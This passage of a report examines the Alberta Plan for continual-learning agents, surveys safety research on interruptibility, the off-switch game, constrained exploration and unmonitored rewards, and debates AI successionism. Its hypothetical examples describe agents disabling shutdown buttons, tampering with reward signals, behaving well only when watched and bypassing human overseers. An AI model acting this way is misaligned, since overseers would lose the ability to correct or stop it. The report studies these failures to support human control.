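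These skills were text files, which another program could read and edit. Oak's options would be separate parts that the agent can delete, which should help, but each would contain a learned policy instead of readable instructions. Oak's own test for deletion, usefulness in planning, would not help much, because an option that earns reward by doing something harmful would pass unless the harm also reduced the reward.

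A repair also has to last. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, reports little evidence on whether repairs hold once an agent resumes learning. It points out that blocking a harmful action doesn't show that its cause is gone, because the agent may later reuse the stored experience behind it. A fixed model that passes a test after a repair will keep the repair, but a continual learner may not, so it has to be tested again after it has had time to learn.

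The Step 1 rule suggests why this might be a problem. Suppose that engineers correct the router on one update in 20, with a target of 1 for waiting, and that ordinary experience supplies a target of 0 on the other 19. Over time *b* settles around the average target,

(1 × 1 + 19 × 0)/20 = 0.05.

The step size affects how fast *b* gets there and how much it fluctuates, but not where it settles. The router would end up with 5 per cent of the caution the engineers wanted, however clearly they explained themselves each time.

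An agent with more inputs could do better by learning to wait in the situations where engineers insist on it. But it might learn to wait only when an engineer is likely to notice, like the router that leaves its clock alone only while watched. Developers could instead change the reward so that ordinary experience favoured waiting too. Otherwise, the engineers would have to keep repeating the correction for as long as the router learned the opposite from its daily work.

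## Safety research that exists for such agents, and where it would fit

When engineers stop or correct a continual learner, they also give it new experience from which it may learn the wrong thing. Researchers have studied this problem and several related ones, mostly in small, simple systems. Two of the best-known results date from 2016, six years before the Alberta Plan, and some of the newer work comes from Alberta.

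### Interruptions that an agent does not learn to avoid

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns more reward. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Suppose, for simplicity, that carrying earns 1, sorting earns 0.6 and an interrupted job earns nothing. Carrying then averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant the shutdowns to change its task. A more capable robot might learn to disable the shutdown button instead.

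Orseau, then at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They call an agent safely interruptible if any bias that interruptions introduce into its behaviour disappears over time. Their method treats an interruption as a forced change in what the robot does, rather than as an event in the robot's world.

Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules estimate how good an action is by moving the old estimate towards a target:

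Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

If somebody stops the robot outside, its next action is to stand still, which has little value. Sarsa uses the value of that action to update its estimate for going outside, so the estimate falls. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, which is still carrying a box, so the interruption doesn't count against going outside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

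An Alberta agent would not meet the conditions of the proof, which assumes discounted reward and a finite number of states, all of which the agent keeps visiting. The proof also requires step sizes that shrink over time, whereas an agent in a changing world needs to keep learning at a useful speed. The button also has to fail occasionally so that the robot can keep exploring. Under one of the paper's schedules, with its constant set to 1, the robot would still ignore about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps, though a smaller constant would make these failures rarer.

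The plan's choice of algorithm may matter more. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments, classifies both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods are easy to fix. Step 4 of the Alberta Plan calls for actor-critic learning, which usually updates its policy with a policy gradient. It is therefore an open question whether the plan's main type of learner can be safely interrupted.

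### An agent that is unsure what people want

An agent that doesn't know exactly what people want may have a reason to keep its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that could do something for a person but is unsure whether she would like the result. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational person allows only what benefits her, so the robot learns from her decision whether the action would benefit her.

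Suppose a router could move traffic to a new line. The move would be worth 10 to the router's users if it went well and −20 if it went badly (these numbers are invented). The router estimates that the move will go well with probability *p*, and an engineer can tell whether it will. Switching the router off is worth 0.

| Router's confidence (*p*) | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect engineer | Gain from asking | Gain if she is wrong 5% of the time |
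|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |

The gain is measured against the router's best alternative, which at 50 per cent is to switch itself off. With a perfect engineer it equals

min(10*p*, 20(1 − *p*)).

Once the router is confident enough to act alone, the engineer helps only by preventing bad outcomes. The gain from consulting her is then the chance of a bad outcome times the harm it would cause, which falls to zero as the router becomes certain. If she decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time, the router does better to bypass her once its confidence passes about 97.4 per cent.

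Bypassing a person can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. But an overconfident router would also bypass the engineer, who then could not correct its confident mistakes.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot uses machine learning to estimate a person's preferences from what she communicates. It never disables the switch if she is fully rational. If she isn't, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then uncertainty may not be enough, as with the router that is 99 per cent sure.

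An agent that learns continually tends to become more confident with experience, which reduces what it gains from asking. But if the world is as big and changeable as Sutton and Javed believe, a well-designed agent should remain unsure about much of it, and to that extent the off-switch game's argument still applies.

Safety approaches that rely on an agent being unsure of its goal fit the Alberta Plan less well. The plan defines the agent's goal as reward, so the agent has no further goal to be unsure about. Being switched off would teach the agent about its goal only if it treated reward as evidence of what people want.

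The game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that with other sources, a robot might disable the switch, gather information itself, and then decide whether to act. A continual learner always has another source because it can try actions and observe the results. Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent doubt everything, because an agent with too little confidence in its own estimates is not much use.

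### Exploring within limits

Agents that learn by trial and error have to make some errors, and a few of these may be too costly to allow. Safety researchers often give the agent a second signal, a cost, and a limit on how much of it the agent may incur. The agent then maximises

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d,

where r is reward, c is cost and d is the limit. Subtracting a penalty from reward lets an agent accept more harm if it earns enough, whereas under this rule no amount of reward justifies exceeding d. However, the limit applies to an average, so it allows disasters that are rare enough. The agent may also have to break the limit to learn where it is.

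In experiments with damaged running robots, Coursey and colleagues found that such limits reduce speeding but can make an agent forget more of what it has learned. On one robot, the average penalty for speeding was 7,368 with a standard learner and 496 with constrained policy optimisation. But when the constrained learner returned to an earlier task, it had lost 59 per cent of the improvement it had made there, compared with 24 per cent for the standard learner. Coursey and colleagues leave open how to handle limits that an agent must never break, such as those on a rocket engine.

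Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, describes a system that prepares for changes in its surroundings by forecasting them and estimating how quickly it can adapt. If it may not adapt in time, it acts more cautiously. In a simulated motorway merge, it broke safety limits less often than systems with fixed limits or none, while earning competitive reward. These results depend on how well the system estimates its current conditions.

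*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea to identify situations that an agent should avoid because it could not adapt safely. It cites work by Dohare, Sutton and colleagues on plasticity as evidence that the ability to adapt can decline. Research from Sutton's group is therefore already useful for safety, because an agent that can no longer learn cannot adjust to a new danger.

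Coursey and colleagues count only "a small number of recent studies" on safe continual reinforcement learning and date the first method to 2015. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), by members of the same team, calls the subject "an understudied and open problem". Tomashevskiy's January 2026 survey, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, also finds few studies, although safe reinforcement learning as a whole is relatively mature. Most of that larger field assumes that the environment stays the same. The survey leaves out catastrophic forgetting, which Coursey's team treats as the main difficulty. The field is small enough that a few more researchers from Alberta could make a noticeable difference.

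### When nobody is there to give the reward

Michael Bowling, one of the plan's three authors, has contributed to one relevant line of work from Alberta. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) consider a household robot that gets its reward from its owner and from sensors around the home. When the owner is out or a sensor fails, the robot sees no reward. They argue that it should not conclude that any behavior is acceptable, or that it can escape bad feedback by avoiding monitoring or damaging the sensors.

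In their framework, the environment produces a true reward at every step, whether or not anyone is watching. A "monitor" determines whether the robot sees a number or a blank. The robot's goal is to maximise the total true reward, including the part it cannot see, plus any reward or penalty for using the monitor.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −10 for spilling water but sees its reward only when its owner is home, which is half the time. If it treats a missing reward as 0, it learns that spills carry no penalty while the owner is out. Parisi and colleagues instead have the robot learn a model of the reward from the steps when the reward is visible. The robot then counts every spill as −10, so it gains nothing by working out of sight.

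Later papers deal with rewards that are hard or impossible to observe. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent may have to do something worse for its task, such as pushing a button, before it can see a reward. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling prove that their method converges to a minimax-optimal policy even if some rewards always stay hidden. Such a policy does as well as possible when the hidden rewards are as low as they could be. For example, the agent chooses a known reward of 0.3 over a hidden one that could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

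These papers used problems small enough to list every state in a table. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) used neural networks instead, with a simulated robot that waters plants. The networks could apply what they had learned in monitored places to unmonitored ones, and sometimes did nearly as well as possible on problems that are formally unsolvable with a table. But they could also generalise too far and predict rewards that weren't there.

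Mohammedalamen and Bowling's remedy is to sample several models of the reward and train the agent on those under which it does worst. If eight of ten models predict a reward of 1 for watering a cactus and two predict −1, the average is 0.6, so an ordinary agent waters it. An agent that considers only the two worst models expects −1 and leaves the cactus alone.

This research does not cover reward tampering, because its learning methods assume that any reward the agent sees is correct. They can handle a broken clock that shows nothing, but not one that the router has altered to show delays shorter than the real ones. Extending them to false rewards would be an obvious next project.

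Mohammedalamen and Bowling list "Safe RL" among their paper's keywords, so at least one of the plan's authors has worked on a safety problem outside the plan. The monitored framework came after the plan's October 2022 draft, but Mohammedalamen and others had begun work on cautious agents by 2021.

### Targets that cannot be reached

An agent that sets its own targets can set impossible ones. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied planning agents that imagine future states and then try to reach them. Most of these agents accepted the targets they generated without checking them, even though some were permanently or temporarily impossible. Zhao describes the resulting behaviour as delusional and calls it a safety risk.

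The proposed solution is a separate component that learns to judge whether a target is feasible, so the agent can reject infeasible ones. Adding it considerably improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent. But the component checks only whether the agent can reach a target, not whether it should. A router can easily reach a state in which its clock always shows zero delay, so the component would accept that target.

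### Where this work would fit in the plan

The following match between safety research and the plan's steps is this report's own analysis, not that of Sutton's group or the safety researchers.

| Steps | Safety question | Possible first project |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7: average reward, continuing problems, planning | Does the agent learn to prevent interruptions? | Add a pause, and a way to disable it, to the test problems |
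| 9: search control and exploration | Can the agent learn about dangers without causing harm? | Predict costs and imagine risky actions before trying them |
| 10–11: subtasks and Oak | Are the agent's own subtasks feasible and within limits? | Check each subtask before learning a skill for it |
| 12: intelligence amplification | Does the agent still defer to its partner? | Let the partner veto plans, and measure how many bad ones she catches |

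Sutton and colleagues suggest queueing and foraging among the test problems for Step 6. It would be easy to add an operator to these problems who sometimes pauses the agent. Step 7 starts with small tables of states, which is close to the setting of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs. The designers would have to record a forced action as the agent's own choice. Otherwise the agent's model would learn to predict pauses, and the agent could plan around them.

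Those proofs assume discounting, so they don't settle whether an agent that maximizes average reward would leave the pause alone. If the agent expects no more interruptions, it has no reason to disable the pause. But it also has no reason not to, because losing some reward once in disabling it wouldn't change the long-run average. Step 5 includes learning "differential" values, which also count temporary gains and losses relative to the average. These might lead the agent to avoid that loss by leaving the pause alone, but this would need testing.

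Step 9 could build on Step 3, in which the agent learns to predict signals other than reward. One of these signals could be a safety cost. The agent could then prioritize planning for situations where the predicted cost is high or uncertain. It could also save unfamiliar actions for times when somebody is watching, as Parisi and colleagues suggest for the household robot.

In Step 10, a feasibility check could keep the agent from trying to learn skills for impossible subtasks. Oak would need this check even more in Step 11, because its option keyboard can combine skills. For example, a router might combine "empty the queue" with "keep every line busy", even though it could perhaps only achieve them separately.

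Feasible subtasks also need limits. An option's model already predicts how much reward the agent will collect while the option runs, and it could predict cost the same way. Oak could then delete any option whose predicted cost is too high, even if it is useful for planning.

For Step 12, an exo-cortex could play a version of the off-switch game by proposing its plans and waiting for its partner's approval. Improving the partner's judgement might then make human control last longer. In the router example, an engineer who is wrong 5 per cent of the time is worth asking until the router is 97.4 per cent confident. If better tools reduced her errors to 1 per cent, she would be worth asking until it was about 99.5 per cent confident. But the tools would have to help her judge the agent's own plans, not just speed up her other work.

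There is a little experimental evidence that agents can learn from a partner to accept interruption. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent in a grid world had to pass a cell that had a 50 per cent chance of freezing it, but it could first press a button that prevented this interruption. An agent rewarded only for speed learns to press the button. After 50 queries to a "parent" that never favours avoiding interruption, the trained agent never chose to press it in 100 trials. In a separate test, the agent still behaved optimally in 96 of 100 trials after the supervisor left, but in the other four it ran into a wall. The method works only if the parent understands what the button does.

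### Would results from simple settings carry over?

Most of these results come from tables, grids and single-round games, and evidence suggests that success in one simple setting may not carry over even to another. One of Coursey's remedies, which subtracts a safety penalty from reward, had the lowest penalties of any method on both running robots. On the first robot, it also forgot little and still earned 78 per cent of the standard learner's reward. But with the same remedy, the robot arm failed most of its tasks.

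Sutton's group can hardly leave this work out because it began in simple settings, since the Alberta Plan also takes up each problem in a simple setting before a harder one. Research on monitored rewards moved from tables in 2024 to neural networks in 2026, and the work with neural networks exposed a problem that could not be seen with tables.

Safety failures in simple settings probably carry over to larger agents better than successes. Orseau and Armstrong need only two states to show that Sarsa can learn to avoid interruptions, and adding more states would not remove the cause. A success is weaker evidence, because a larger agent may have options that the small one lacked. Designers will usually notice when a learning method fails to scale, because the agent performs badly, but an agent whose safety method has failed may perform very well. Sutton's group would therefore need to repeat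 any safety tests on each new prototype, starting with the first one in Step 8.

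## Whether belief in succession explains the omission, and what it costs

Some of this safety research already existed in 2022, so Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski could have included it in their plan. One explanation for why they didn't is that Sutton is content for AI to succeed humanity. Whether that explanation is right is a separate question from whether the omission does harm, though people who find his views alarming tend to make both claims together. The loss would be the same if the three men had left safety out only because they were busy with other problems. It could also be small, even if successionism was the whole reason, provided somebody else did the work.

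### Evidence that Sutton's views shaped the plan

Sutton was already objecting to "super-intelligent slaves" about seven years before the plan appeared, so his views could have influenced it. He also linked them to the plan in public. In the May 2023 keynote announcing Openmind, he contrasted "tool AI", which is powerful only when a person uses it, with "agent AI", which learns from experience. Taproot Edmonton reports that he compared agent AI to a child who might teach its parents "something fundamental", and described a longstanding human goal of understanding and improving ourselves, to the point of creating "new beings". A researcher who sees agents this way is unlikely to list controlling them as a research problem.

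But the plan doesn't follow his principle where it would matter most, because designers still choose the agent's reward. If the principle had guided the design, the plan would probably include at least one step on agents that choose their own goals.

Sutton has also written about safety since the Alberta Plan, in his 2025 chapter with David Silver. Silver may have supplied much of the safety material, but Sutton shares authorship. His views on succession evidently don't stop him from publishing on safety when a co-author cares about it.

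He also believes the danger is overblown, which would explain the omission just as well. A researcher who thought so would leave safety out even if he wanted people to stay in charge forever.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the plan came from a practical need to break his group's general ideas into smaller pieces. Asked why he had devoted his career to reinforcement learning, he said he was trying to figure out the mind. When he took his job in Alberta in 2003, AI was out of fashion and he had been seriously ill with cancer for years. He now thinks he kept working out of habit, or possibly vanity. None of these reasons depends on a belief in succession, though people don't always know their own motives.

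### Whether the plan would have left safety out anyway

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a smoker gets lung cancer, since some non-smokers get it too. They compare how often the disease occurs in each group. Let *p* be the share of research plans that omit safety among leaders who favour succession, and *q* the share among otherwise similar leaders who don't. The chance that the view was needed for a given omission is then

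(*p* − *q*)/*p*,

assuming that the view never makes anyone more likely to include safety.

With invented numbers, if successionists omit safety 95 per cent of the time and others 80 per cent, the chance that belief in succession explains the omission is 15/95, or about 16 per cent. If others omit it only 30 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 65/95, or about 68 per cent. The chance therefore depends mostly on *q*, the rate at which others omit safety. Nobody has measured *q*, but several comparisons suggest that it is high.

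Carmack is probably the closest comparison. He shares Sutton's interest in agents that learn from experience, but his argument that safety work is premature doesn't rely on AI replacing humans.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, reached a similar conclusion, though he works outside reinforcement learning. In an interview with The Hub, a Canadian publication, he compared demands for safe human-level AI to asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had invented them. His argument is about engineering, so someone who opposes succession could accept it.

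Doubts about the danger are also common in Alberta. The Logic's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* quotes Janssen, the co-chief executive of the Edmonton company AltaML, who found the 2023 statement on extinction "so outlandish". Her company applies AI, and a wish for machines to inherit the Earth is an unlikely explanation for her reaction.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated. Among the academics, 70 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, and much of the worry about reward maximisers depends on it. Ignorance is unlikely to explain Sutton's omission, since he has argued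 with safety researchers for years, but it could easily explain why many other research plans leave out human control.

### Basic research, distance and small teams

In a short interview with the podcast TalkRL at a 2025 conference in Alberta, Joseph Modayil, who runs Openmind, described the institute's purpose as understanding minds and sharing that understanding. Large language models don't interest him much because they don't explain the intelligence of a squirrel. He wants to know how complexity emerges from a stream of experience, as it does in a young animal. A section on human control would seem out of place to somebody studying that question.

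Modayil said the work might take one decade or five, though he would be surprised if there were no substantial progress within ten years. The host didn't ask about safety, so the interview gives no direct evidence of Modayil's opinion on it. His timescale does make the omission easier to understand. It is a weaker explanation for Keen, where Sutton and Carmack hoped for a prototype by 2030, and a long timescale is a poor excuse for omitting safety research when the researchers are trying to shorten it.

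Team size explains the omission better in some cases than in others. Openmind had three people when Sutton announced it, according to Golob, and BetaKit calls Oak Lab a boutique firm. Neither could easily run a separate safety programme. But the plan came from three professors with students and a DeepMind office, and they could have added a paragraph naming the problem and inviting others to work on it with very little effort.

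The Alberta Plan has three authors, and a joint plan contains what all of them agree to pursue. Sutton's opinions could therefore have kept safety out only if Bowling and Pilarski shared them, deferred to him or didn't care enough to insist. Bowling's later work on agents that can't always see their reward is evidence against the idea that he thinks safety is unimportant. The three might also have disagreed about safety and dropped it for that reason, in which case Sutton's views would have mattered indirectly. Bowling and Pilarski could settle this by saying whether the three of them ever discussed a safety step.

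Khurram Javed, who started Oak Lab with Sutton, also talks about removing people from the loop, but his reason is practical. To build a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat, an engineer would first have to work out what training data it needed, whereas an agent could learn from its own flights. Javed also wants people to be able to teach their own copies of a model. These are the concerns of someone who expects to keep using AI, and they are not evidence that he agrees with Sutton about succession.

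Sutton's views on succession probably made it easier to leave safety out of the plan, but it would likely have been omitted anyway. Those views may better explain why he hasn't treated the omission as a fault since then.

### Could the work cause the belief?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues the reverse, that building AI makes people receptive to successionism. Most people who work on advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. This conflict is uncomfortable, and so is the prospect of becoming obsolete. In his account, successionism relieves the discomfort by making AI's builders heroes on the right side of history and promising a good future, so it tends to spread whether or not it is true.

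Kulveit thinks successionist ideas usually recombine older ones, such as disgust at human cruelty, concern for the welfare of machines, or belief in inevitable progress. He quotes Sutton to illustrate the claim that AIs are our children. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous because it provides "moral cover" for something people would otherwise recognise as evil.

If Kulveit is right, Sutton's belief in succession and the plan's omission of safety research may both come from the wish to get on with the work. Giving up the belief would then change little, because Sutton could relieve the same discomfort by deciding that the risk is low. Kulveit lists this as one of the more popular ways to relieve it.

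Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, objected to this explanation when discussing *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. One pointed out that people could dismiss belief in AI risk the same way, by saying that believers enjoy having a secret, high-stakes insight. Another complained that people interested in how ideas spread mostly want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong.

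Kulveit replied that many ideas spread because they are useful or true, but that successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms he describes, and that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position in ethics. He conceded that belief in AI risk is also a strange case.

Kulveit's theory fits Sutton only moderately well. Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest for people who are close to the development of general intelligence, both in time and socially. Sutton's slides on slavery and succession date from about 2015, when few people thought general intelligence was near. Sutton also believes the dangers are overblown, so he would have less guilt to relieve. A defender of the theory could say that this belief is how he relieves it, but then no observation of Sutton would count against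 the theory, which is a good reason not to apply it to individuals. The theory also isn't evidence that succession would be bad.

### How many researchers want succession?

In the *Wall Street Journal* essay that Landymore summarises, David Price says he used to divide AI leaders into optimists, who thought they could align AI with human interests, and doomers, who wanted to call a time-out. He then met a third type who wondered what the big deal was, and he calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". Sutton is their most distinguished advocate, but Landymore notes that Sutton doesn't make decisions at the big technology companies or design their models.

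The surveys discussed here don't measure how many researchers agree with him. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. An audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on a slightly altered version before the event started, so the results depend heavily on who is asked.

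These numbers measure what people expect, not what they want. A researcher who answers 50 per cent might dread the outcome, and one who answers 5 per cent might mildly regret that it is so unlikely. Somebody who hopes for a peaceful handover might also deny that it counts as disempowerment.

Field came a little closer by asking for reactions to nine statements, though none concerned replacing humanity. One was that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about, and 57 per cent agreed. Successionists often start from this premise, but so do people who only want to avoid cruelty to machines. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied, so even a direct question about replacing humanity would have left some doubt about the views of the rest.

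A useful survey would describe a specific outcome, such as AI replacing humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and ask whether it would be acceptable with people's consent and whether it would be acceptable without it. Sutton says change should be voluntary, so he might answer the two questions differently.

So far there are only impressions of how common belief in succession is among AI researchers. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who conducts long off-the-record interviews with researchers at AI companies, told Qureshi in June 2026 that some prominent people don't care whether humans keep control, or would prefer that they lose it. One complained to her at a workshop that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after general intelligence arrives. She doesn't think this view is common in the laboratories.

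Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls the view "highly influential". Its reporter attended a symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity, where the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Attendance doesn't prove agreement, though, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, told Carson that it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him, which suggests that Faggella himself doesn't think belief in succession is widespread.

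If few researchers favour succession and many leave safety out of their plans, belief in succession can't explain most of the omissions. It could still explain the Alberta Plan's omission, but the critics would need evidence specific to that plan.

### What a worthy successor would require

Faggella's position also shows that someone can want AI to take over and still have reason to value safety research. He describes consciousness as a flame that humanity carries for now and that AI might carry further. On this view, handing the world to a machine that felt nothing would be a catastrophe. Anyone who holds this view has reason to want a test for consciousness, and some assurance that a successor would keep whatever made it worthy. That assurance would be especially hard to get with a continual learner, whose values could change after the handover.

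Faggella and Carson could therefore agree on some experiments, since both would want to know what an agent has come to value and whether its values last. They would disagree about what to do with an agent that passed these tests. They would also disagree about work that ties AI permanently to human wishes, since Vox reports that successionists think it wrong even to align AIs with human values.

A less demanding attendee at the symposium, a researcher from a large AI company, told Vox's reporter that human extinction would be acceptable "on the cosmic level", because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on in them. This reasoning does not apply to an Alberta agent, which would learn mainly from its own experience.

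The presence of staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind makes it harder to argue that belief in succession by itself leads to the omission of safety research. Both companies do a lot of safety research while employing people who are at least curious about succession. An organisation's research depends on its leaders, customers and critics as well as on its researchers' private hopes.

### What the omission may cost

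Neither Kulveit nor Sun discusses the Alberta Plan. Their complaints are about the AI industry, so applying them to Sutton's group takes some inference.

The most direct loss is knowledge. People who spend years designing step-size rules and option models learn how these fail, and much of what they learn never reaches a paper. An outsider studying whether an agent unlearns its caution would have to rediscover it. LeCun uses a turbojet comparison to defend waiting, but it also supports this point. The people best placed to make jet engines safe were those who built them, so if Alberta's agents are the new design, its engineers are best placed to make those agents safe.

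The omission also affects students. Sutton's students, including Silver and Javed, have gone on to lead the field, and a student looking for a thesis topic in the plan will find problems across twelve steps, none labelled as safety. Field found that the experts who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned. Learning about the problem may make people worry, or worried people may just read more about it. Either way, a student who has never encountered the idea that an agent might resist being switched off is unlikely to test for it.

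Sun described how status affects these choices. In Silicon Valley, she said, "doomer" has become an insult for people who want to slow down or regulate technology, and it steers impressionable young people away from careful work. This matters because talent is so scarce. According to the interview's summary, technical safety research seems better protected from the stigma, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have raised the alarm.

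Sutton's remark that the doomers are "out of line" can presumably make safety research less respectable, if Hinton's warnings can make it more so. That harm would come from Sutton's public statements, so adding a thirteenth step on safety to the plan would only partly undo it.

### Bengio, Hinton and the missing witness

Bengio and Hinton, the two other Canadian Turing Award winners who helped create modern AI, have taken the opposite side. Both signed the 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports. Bengio has founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to develop AI that is safe by design.

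*Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* covers why Bengio, who opposes successionism, thinks the AI aspirations of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, should be criminalised. Vox recounts that Page wanted to let digital minds take over, and in 2015 accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting. A law against trying to replace humanity might be reasonable, but one against hoping for it would punish an opinion and make it even harder to find out how many researchers share it.

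Famous scientists such as Bengio and Hinton already warn politicians about AI, but politicians lack someone of similar standing who has spent a career on agents that never stop learning. Such a person could tell a regulator that approving a model before release means little if the model will be different a week later, and could suggest what to require instead. Sutton would be ideal for this, but he tells governments it is far too early to regulate.

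Policymakers might well listen to a better-informed proposal. On her trips to Washington in early 2026, Sun found that they had begun scrambling for ideas about AI because their constituents were worried. She thinks indifference to human control among influential researchers makes it hard to advance policy. That seems right for laws meant to keep people in charge. It is less true of narrower measures that even a successionist could support, such as reporting an agent's failures.

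Sutton's scepticism also has some value to policymakers. Somebody should consider how a government might abuse the power to decide who may build AI, and Bengio and Hinton have less reason than he does to dwell on it.

### Can others do the work?

Specialisation is normal in science. The people who discover a drug often leave the safety trials to others, and nobody accuses them of indifference to patients. Because Openmind shares its work, safety researchers elsewhere can study its algorithms without asking permission. Doing the work itself would take a large share of the staff at a company like Oak Lab. If the team grows to ten, one person on safety would be a tenth of it.

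All this is fair, but drug companies can rely on trials because the law requires them and somebody pays for them. No one has a comparable duty to test continual learners, and Coursey and colleagues found only a small number of studies on keeping such agents safe. Outsiders also tend to test an algorithm late, once it is public, whereas a colleague can suggest a different reward before anyone builds further steps on it. Sutton's group could get some of this benefit with little effort by telling outsiders which designs it is considering and which problems it would like them to examine.

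The other reply is that a field needs people who disagree. Sutton's career is good evidence of this. He kept working on reinforcement learning when most of his colleagues had no interest in it, and his methods now help train the language models he criticises. If every laboratory had to adopt Bengio's priorities, unfashionable ideas about safety might also go unexplored.

Disagreement helps research mainly when the two sides engage with each other's claims. Field found that experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and that the first camp was less familiar with the second's vocabulary. Sutton fits neither camp, because he expects AI to be an agent and doesn't want to control it. When he debated succession with Patel, listeners could see exactly where they disagreed. The Alberta Plan gives critics much less to respond to. If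 Sutton thinks a well-designed agent would get along with people unaided, he could state that as a prediction about his own prototypes, and someone who doubts it could design an experiment to test it.
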